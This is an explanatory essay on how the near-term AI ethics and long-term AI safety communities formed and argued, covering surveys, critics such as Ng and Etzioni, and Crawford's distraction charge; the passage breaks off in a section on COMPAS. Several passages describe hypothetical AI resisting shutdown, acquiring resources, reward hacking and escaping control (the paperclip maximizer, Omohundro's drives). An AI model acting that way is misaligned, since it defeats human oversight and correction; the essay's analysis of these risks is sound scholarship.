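# The split between near-term and long-term AI risk: how it formed and how it shaped funding

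## The two communities and the terms used for them

People who worry about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to society are split between those who focus on near-term risks and those who focus on long-term ones. The split became plain around 2014. Some researchers studied harm from systems already in use or about to enter use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and unsafe vehicles. Others feared that much more capable systems, perhaps decades away, could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the two sets of issues belonged to "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", but argued that it was wrong to see the issues as disconnected. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the groups factions and named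 them "presentists" and "futurists", though he allowed that some experts belonged to both.

Near-term issues are harms from AI systems in use or close to it. Long-term issues are either the risks people expect from much more capable systems or effects that last far into the future, and writers often shift between the two senses. AI ethics is the research community centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. AI safety is the community that tries to keep increasingly capable AI from causing accidents or catastrophe. Its technical safety research is mathematical and experimental work on making systems do what people intend, as distinct from work on policy or strategy. Both communities are narrower than Baum's factions, which also include engineers with no particular interest in social harm and enthusiasts who simply want to build a thinking machine.

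Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

An experiment that Michael Tschantz presented in Montreal in December 2014 is a fair example of AI ethics research. Tschantz and Anupam Datta started web browsers with no stored history and treated each one as a separate Google user. Some users were "men" and some were "women", but they were otherwise identical, including in their searches. The men received far more advertisements connected with jobs paying over $200,000. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who attended, described the result and its difficulties in a post on the blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014).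 The advertisements were for career coaching, so the advertisers might have decided that men were more likely to pay. Google also changed its algorithm constantly, so the same test might have given a different result an hour later, and it was unclear what statistical significance would mean.

Another talk that day presented a remedy by Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues. Deleting race from a hiring model does little good if the model still has the applicant's postcode, which carries much of the same information. The three researchers defined precisely when such traces are gone, and proposed giving the model only each applicant's percentile rank within their own group. O'Neil approved of the proposal and pointed out that it amounts to affirmative action.

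AI safety researchers had no comparable system to test. Their best-known problem is the "paperclip maximizer", which *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, traces to a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is a hypothetical, very capable machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine is not malicious, but it has reason to take resources, because people and their cities consist of matter that could become paperclips, and to resist being switched off, because it would then make none. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop similar drives to preserve itself and acquire resources. The research problem is how to specify a goal, or build a machine that accepts correction, so that a small mistake in the goal does not lead to disaster once the machine is very good at pursuing it.

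Datta and Tschantz could test a product that millions of people used, while Bostrom was reasoning about a machine that nobody knew how to build. AI researchers had particular reasons to dislike talk of such machines.

### Roots before 2014

The idea is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a former co-worker of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever need make, and the passage's only warning is the condition he attached, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The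 Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010), a history of the field by one of its veterans, reprints the passage.

Good otherwise wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. He opened the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by saying that human survival depends on building one early. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, a prediction that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

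That forecast was not the only one to fail. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared in a 1957 talk that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Disappointment led to funding cuts more than once. In Britain, a pessimistic 1973 survey by James Lighthill gave the government grounds to end support for AI research at most universities. In the United States, the cuts came in the 1980s, after a commercial boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel discussion at which Drew McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among experienced researchers. Their unease proved justified. Several AI companies closed, and according to Nilsson, the American military research agency DARPA cut its budget for basic AI and a related computing programme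 by about a third between 1987 and 1989, from $47 million to $31 million.

During this "AI winter" researchers turned to modest, achievable goals, such as adding a little inference to a database or a speech recogniser to a larger product. Many stopped talking about human-level machines. Nilsson, whom Baum quotes, attributed this to a fear of "losing our respectability". Nilsson himself had argued since 1995 that the field should put more effort into general intelligence, and he expected human-level AI sometime in the twenty-first century.

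Someone could doubt current AI methods and still take the distant prospect seriously. Jacob Schwartz, who presided over some of the DARPA cuts, including the cut to one of Nilsson's projects, thought AI's successes had been narrow and its broader hopes repeatedly disappointed. Yet in 1987 he wrote that if artificial intelligences were possible, superintelligences might follow swiftly, and that such machines would create "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history".

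While the professionals kept quiet, outsiders took up the subject. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Most of this early work's associations would not have reassured computer scientists who remembered the 1980s. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the work had close ties to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and depended heavily on two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

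A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) assessed long-term AI futures in 2009. Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, commissioned the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who would become two of the best-known sceptics about long-term risk. One subgroup examined the pace of AI and the fear of losing control, another examined shorter-term challenges, and another examined ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

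The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The chairs limited the comparison, writing that the biologists had faced an emergency, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The panel's members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was.

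The division between near-term and long-term risk already existed in 2009, as a way to divide work within one panel. Four years later, people could still argue about both in one room. At the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired a session called "What If We Succeed?". The speakers included Joanna Bryson, who had written on the ethics of AI and robots since 1996, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalled an intense but cordial argument, before a full hall late on a Friday afternoon, over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. Bryson would have called the subject AI ethics, but Russell resisted the name.

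### The events of 2014

By then, progress in AI had begun to change some researchers' minds. In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2008 and 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he saw a different sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. For half a century, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply the sights and sounds. Deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, was now supplying them, so the older techniques had input to work with. Selman found no consensus about what to do in response.

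Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned the worry into a long and careful argument. Bostrom reasoned that intelligence and goals are separate, so a brilliant machine could still pursue a worthless goal, and that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. If one system pulled far enough ahead of everyone else, people might get no second chance to correct its goals, so they would need to solve the problem of control beforehand. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also warned publicly that year that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Baum says the book's sober tone and the standing of its new allies won the long-term view a burst of serious consideration, but that a backlash soon followed.

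The AI ethics community gained a meeting place in the same year. On 12 December, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a one-day workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML), at the machine learning conference then known as NIPS. Its starting point was a 90-day review of "big data", ordered by President Obama in January, which had concluded that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally. The organisers wanted to treat this as a technical problem as well as a legal one. In the workshop abstract on the NeurIPS site, they asked how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) while keeping it accurate, which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful, and how to test an existing system for compliance with a policy. The workshops grew into a conference, first called FAT* and then FAccT, which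 is now the main academic venue for the subject.

At the end of 2014, FAT/ML and AI safety were both newcomers asking the AI field to take on problems it had mostly left alone. When O'Neil left an industry job in 2011 to study the kind of questions FAT/ML took up, she knew of nobody else working on them. The AAAI panel's interim report does not mention discrimination by algorithm. Horvitz (2014), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also omits it from the eighteen topics it proposes for a century-long research programme at Stanford, but includes privacy, jobs, warfare and the loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz wanted researchers to examine the fear of losing control even if it proved groundless, because the research might either calm people or show them what to do.

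### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the early support for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its members compare causes partly by neglectedness, or how little work a problem receives relative to its importance. Many of them give to global health. Others hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks today.

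In Baum's account of the argument, if all human lives count equally, then arguably so do the lives of people not yet born, who could vastly outnumber people alive now. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people will live if humanity survives the coming centuries. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average, which is why some people rank extinction above nearly every present harm even when they think it unlikely. The argument is not specific to AI. Someone who accepts it would weigh the risk of a dangerous superintelligence mainly against nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all against biased software. Baum found this ranking harsh and noted the irony that longtermists pass over racial bias because of the same principle of equality that makes it wrong.

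The argument rests on at least two questionable assumptions. The first is that the absence of people who never come to exist is a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers reject. The second is that someone acting today can tell what will lower the risk. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades also doesn't need the argument, because they can worry about people who are already alive.

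### Main events, 2014 to 2020

*Timeline of AI safety* records most of the safety events below. Its yearly highlights for the period do not mention FAT/ML or the conference that grew from it.

- **2014:** publication of *Superintelligence*; founding of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology; first FAT/ML workshop (12 December).
- **2015:** Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI; open letter on AI research priorities; founding of OpenAI.
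- **2016:** White House workshops on AI; ProPublica's investigation of racial bias in criminal risk scores; the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, makes AI safety a focus area; launch of the Partnership on AI.
- **2017:** Asilomar conference and AI Principles; Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.
- **2018:** first FAT* conference (February), with Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of facial analysis software in its *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*.
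- **2019:** launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2.
- **2020:** OpenAI's GPT-3; Andrew Critch and David Krueger's research agenda on existential safety, known as ARCHES; Gebru's departure from Google (December).

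## The charge that catastrophic risk was science fiction

When Hawking and Musk warned in 2014 that AI might threaten humanity, many of the public rebuttals came from people who built AI, who said the danger was too fanciful or too remote to deserve serious work. Industry lobbyists and policy groups made the same charge once governments began to ask about AI. Ethics scholars such as Kate Crawford also objected to talk of superintelligence, but mainly because they thought it drew attention away from people AI was already harming. That objection does not depend on superintelligence being unlikely.

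The critics had four arguments and often mixed them together. Some said it was too early to do useful work on the problem, and some said experts didn't expect such a machine soon. Others thought the fear came from confusing intelligence with will or consciousness. Still others worried that alarm would lead to bad regulation or another collapse in funding.

### What the critics told the White House

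In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI and asked the public for information. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints passages from the replies and warns that MIRI's cuts removed important nuance from some of them.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made the charge most bluntly: "Fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs." He argued that because nobody could quantify the risk, officials should not talk as if they knew it existed. Hagemann did not oppose safety research, however. He cited OpenAI as evidence that private companies were already addressing the more speculative worries, and he quoted with approval a Future of Life Institute passage that called for supporting such research.

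AAAI, the field's main scientific society, was also less dismissive than it first appears. Stephen Smith wrote on its behalf that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. He thought people had wrongly concluded from successes on narrow problems, such as AlphaGo's at the board game Go, that AI had general, human-level intelligence. But he also called research on making AI safer "urgently needed" and proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could still oversee them. He saw losing control of an AI system as no different from losing control of any other autonomous system.

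Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI (ACM SIGAI), blamed the media for relying on science fiction and on "celebrity non-experts". He wrote that broadly intelligent machines with superhuman abilities were decades away and might never come. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce attributed the fear of rogue AI to the mistaken idea that machines can acquire a will and consciousness of their own.

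Not all companies building AI agreed with the Chamber. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money to help researchers start early on systems that understand and share their users' values. Andrew Kim of Google praised both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the work on bias by Moritz Hardt, co-founder of FAT/ML. Manuel Beltran of Boeing went further and wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

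Good had expected the charge half a century earlier. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price reminded the White House that Good had admitted his remarks might look fanciful but thought them "worthy of emphasis outside science fiction".

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of the charge came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a longer version of the remark, quoted in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he allowed that people might be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, perhaps hundreds of years from now, but said it was "just not productive to work on that right now". According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a reposting of the interview, he saw no "realistic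 path" from the AI of the day to the AI that people feared. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng later made the comparison shorter and harsher, pointing out that nobody had even landed on the planet.

The remark assumes that work on a distant risk is not useful now, which does not follow if preparing for it takes as long as developing the technology. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already answered the point. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that work should begin anyway because making such systems safe would take several decades of research and coordination, much as with climate change.

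Ng had a stronger case when he questioned whether the research would be useful. Nobody in 2015 knew what a very capable AI would look like, and research on the wrong design might have been wasted. So it matters whether any part of the problem could be studied on existing systems. In his reply to the White House, Bostrom listed four topics that he called "shovel ready". One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective literally but not as intended. Another was interruptibility, or how to remove an algorithm's incentive to resist being stopped, on which his institute had already worked with Google DeepMind. Unlike overcrowding on Mars, Ng's comparison, both problems could already be studied in small existing programs.

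Ng's colleagues mostly held a milder form of his view. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Respondents read an argument by Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI might do exactly what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Seventy per cent thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field. Only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable.

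*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2016 survey in the autumn of 2023 with a much larger group. This time 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, though respondents still did not generally rate it above other problems as something to work on today. 70% wanted society to give safety research in general higher priority, up from 48% in 2016. The survey defined safety research broadly enough to include policy research and work on making algorithms understandable, so this result is weaker support for work on superintelligence than it sounds.

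### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle what experts thought by surveying them. His September 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf that March to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to AI, and 80 of them replied. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it.

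- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%
- Never: 25%

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and on that reading 92.5% of the Fellows saw no reason to worry.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone in his survey about a threat. Russell had taken part himself and answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni counted as evidence that he was not worried. Bostrom had never said that superintelligence was close. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have written the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and that by his logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

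Dafoe and Russell also told the story of Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about how far away a technology is, but not how often that happens. Herbert Simon's 1957 forecasts were just as wrong, but because he expected advances too soon.

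Etzioni's reply in November was friendly. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He did not address the main objection, and wrote that "time will tell". His question was reasonable for a good sample, but it could not support his headline.

Etzioni had a better case against the survey he was trying to replace. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, partly because some people regarded the whole issue as science fiction. Of their 170 respondents, 72 had attended AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and 43 came from a philosophy conference that Müller had organised. Only 29 came from the list of the hundred most cited AI authors. But those 29 did not dismiss the issue. Their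 median estimate gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and then a 50% chance of something far better than humans within another 30 years. These estimates put superintelligence well beyond Etzioni's 25 years, so his Fellows and Bostrom's leading authors may not have disagreed. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the leading authors also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

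### Larger surveys of timing and risk

Later surveys polled many more researchers with no connection to Bostrom, though the people running the surveys often had one. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, among others, supported the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

| Survey | Carried out | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
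|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 2013 | 29 | 2050 | 8% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 2% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% (median), 9% (mean) |

Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person, while Grace and colleagues defined it as one that can do every task better and more cheaply than a human worker. An "extremely bad" outcome means something on the scale of human extinction.

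These numbers are unreliable because they change with how the question is asked. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The two groups should have agreed, but the first put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Estimates of extinction may be even less reliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question.

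Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions had an "AI-doomer" perspective. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, and if many sceptics declined as he did, the results overstate concern.

Still, refuting Etzioni's headline takes much less precision than forecasting a date. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Experts who gave these answers may have been wrong, but they did not regard the risk as fiction.

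About 55% of the same researchers thought that the public's concerns about future AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher could evidently believe that most people worried about AI for bad reasons and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who study them, but it is equally possible that people who find the subject silly don't read about it. These explanations are hard to distinguish with a survey.

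### Intelligence and will

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam collected the views of sceptical AI researchers in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* One of them, Etzioni, said the dystopian vision was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of eminent researchers who took the risk seriously, but expressed doubt that competing lists of names were a good guide to the disagreement.

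The argument works against films about robots that wake up and rebel, but it mostly fails against Bostrom. His paperclip example doesn't require consciousness, malice or a wish for freedom. Nate Soares of MIRI told the White House that the worry was about machines that pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differ from what people intended. Dafoe and Russell made the same point and traced it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who stated the problem in 1960.

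Etzioni's wording is harder to dismiss than the Chamber of Commerce's because engineers can choose to leave autonomy out. A program that only answers questions does not need to gather resources. His argument therefore depended on people choosing not to build capable systems that act for themselves. Companies have since built and sold such systems because customers want work done for them.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a more careful version of the objection. It argued that evolution gave humans and other social animals a drive to dominate, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. Omohundro would answer that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to acquire power. Researchers in the 2023 survey were divided on roughly this point. Asked about the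 AI systems of 2043, 82% thought it likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. But of the eleven traits the survey asked about, taking actions to gain power was the only one whose median answer fell below an even chance.

### Regulation and another AI winter

Koenig's submission stated the fear of losing funding most clearly. He wrote that AI had been through waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism, and that the disappointment that followed could cause a backlash against research. Smith likewise asked people not to curtail AI research because of "false perceptions of threat".

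Anyone who had lived through the 1980s had reason to fear a backlash, but the funding cuts of 1973 and 1987 followed unmet promises about AI and had little to do with fear that it would succeed. This history supports Koenig's warning about hype better than it supports a warning about alarm. No collapse came, and investment grew enormously in the years when warnings about catastrophic risk were loudest. Some of the people giving those warnings founded AI companies.

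The fear of regulation was premature in 2016. MIRI was as alarmed as any organisation that replied to the White House, yet it recommended against broad regulation and asked for research instead. It later came to favour an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, so Hagemann's worry about where such talk might lead had some basis. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* records that by June 2026 the US government had used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Whether such measures are bad policy depends on how large the danger is, and the argument from regulation does not settle that.

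### What became of the charge

Famous sceptics were still easy to find in 2017, when *the fearless side of the great debate* described most mainstream AI researchers, Mark Zuckerberg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as unafraid of AI. Not all of these sceptics doubted the technology. Kurzweil expected machines to overtake people within a few decades and looked forward to it.

The balance of famous people on each side of the argument changed in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies deep learning, left Google that May to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had come to suspect that digital networks might have a better way of learning than brains do, partly because many copies of one network can immediately share what each has learned.

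Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, changed his mind in the same months. He had known the arguments for years but, by his own account, had set them aside because human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away. After ChatGPT, he thought it might be only years or a few decades away. Another reason, he said, was that it is hard for someone who has spent a career on a technology and feels good about that work to accept that it might be dangerous. In May 2023 he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

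Both men had come to think human-level AI was closer, but neither had discovered a new argument about goals or control. Their changes of mind therefore count mainly against Ng's Mars comparison and Etzioni's horizon. The median researcher did not follow them, and put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 5% both in 2022 and in the autumn of 2023, after the publicity. But researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer in a single year, after shifting by one year in the previous six.

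Ordinary AI researchers were also more worried about other risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a summer 2024 survey question about what one thing most worried people about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. One respondent ruled out "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" like that in the *Terminator* films and worried instead about how people use much stupider AI. Another complained that people talk "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

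O'Donovan and colleagues regard the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety community's priorities. It is good evidence of researchers' priorities but weaker evidence of how likely they think catastrophe is, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The figure for bias, the founding concern of FAT/ML, was only 4.5%, so most AI researchers apparently belonged to neither camp.

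### The argument from distance in 2026

Mathematics offers an unusually clear test of how well researchers judged how far off advanced AI was. In 2016 their median estimate was about 43 years until AI could routinely prove theorems fit for the top journals. In 2023 they estimated 27 years until it could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of one expert panel in 2025 put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at about 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with the use of AI in November 2026, about 24 years ahead of the 2023 forecast.

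Researchers have also expected some advances too early. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and in late 2023 they still placed this in the future. None of the 80 Fellows in Etzioni's survey has been proved wrong so far either. None of them expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense within the ten years that ended in March 2026, and it did not appear. The answers they did choose remain open. But Ng's picture of a problem hundreds of years away, with no path leading to it from present work, has not held up.

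Forecasters have shortened their estimates as well. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2020, users of the prediction site Metaculus thought AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026 they gave even odds of it by 2033, a date two years later than the one they had given a year earlier. Etzioni himself later proposed watching for "canaries", milestones that would give warning before AI became dangerous. *new article from oren etzioni*, a forum discussion of the proposal, objected that it is useful only if the warning comes well before the danger.

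Experts now see a greater risk of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives soon. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and remained a capable assistant, but 10% if by then it matched or surpassed the best humans across mental and physical tasks. If the experts mean what they say, even the lower figure is too high to dismiss as fantasy.

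The people who worry about catastrophic risk have changed their claim too. The World Economic Forum article described human-level AI as unlikely within twenty years. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). If Christiano is right, "long-term" no longer describes the risk he fears. In November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023 about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, although the two questions differed.

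Some people still make the charge in narrower forms. Many researchers doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. LeCun continued to hold that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and in 2024 he was still dismissing talk of existential risk as nonsense. By late 2023 Ng had turned to the argument about regulation, and he now accused some large companies of playing up the fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

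## The charge that catastrophic risk was a distraction

The distraction argument is that attention to future catastrophe takes money, talent and concern away from people whom AI is already harming. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known version of it in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and that this hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She argued that discrimination was already entering the algorithms that categorise people, and that it might be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts.

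In her closing passage, which Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford wrote that the loudest people worrying about catastrophic risk were affluent white men, for whom perhaps the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She wrote that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

The full argument has four steps. AI systems already harm people, most of whom have little power to object. Attention and money for dealing with AI's effects are limited. Talk of future catastrophe uses up some of both. This talk also benefits AI companies, because worrying publicly about a hypothetical machine makes them look responsible while their actual products escape scrutiny. The conclusion would hold without the fourth step, but that step explains why critics often suspected something worse than an honest mistake about priorities.

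The third step is the hardest to establish. Money spent on one cause comes at another's expense only if it would otherwise have gone there, and a well-funded conference on superintelligence does not show that. Crawford's remark about who was worried may explain why rich men took up the subject, but they could still be right about the danger.

### What Crawford and Calo wanted instead

In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* that October, Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote that doctors, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing its sustained effects on people.

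Crawford and Calo considered the existing approaches useful but inadequate. Companies tended to follow industry practice and fix problems after a scandal, as Google did when its image-recognition software labelled a black couple as gorillas. Designers asked future users about their values but usually assumed that the system would be built whatever the answer. Public debate relied on thought experiments, among which Crawford and Calo included the machine that destroys humanity and the trolley problem, which commentators had adapted into a puzzle about whom a driverless car should hit. They complained that the puzzle doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend the money on public transport instead.

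Their alternative was "social-systems analysis", which would trace a system's possible effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It usually worked well, but it instructed doctors to send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The program was trained on records in which these patients rarely appeared among those needing further care, because the hospital automatically sent them to intensive care. Understanding the mistake required knowing the hospital's rules as well as the program.

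They also discussed Chicago, where the police used an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that this made certain people more likely to be targeted by the police without reducing crime. A social-systems analysis would cover the history of policing behind the data and whether the police used similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

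The article is milder than its reputation. According to its subheading, fears about the future are "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems", but in the text Crawford and Calo call thought experiments valuable. Their main request was that governments, foundations and companies invest much more in work like theirs, which funders could have done without cutting Bostrom's funding. The boundary between the two kinds of work was also less clear than they implied. They gave Google's proposed "red button" for stopping a system that seemed to be getting out of control as an example of corporate compliance. For this they cited a technical safety paper on interruptibility, a problem that Bostrom had told the White House was ready to be worked on.

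### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

One harm that Crawford and Calo cited became the most closely studied case in AI ethics. COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) took two years of scores, obtained through a public records request, and checked which defendants were arrested for a new offence within two years. It counted any score above 4 as "higher risk".

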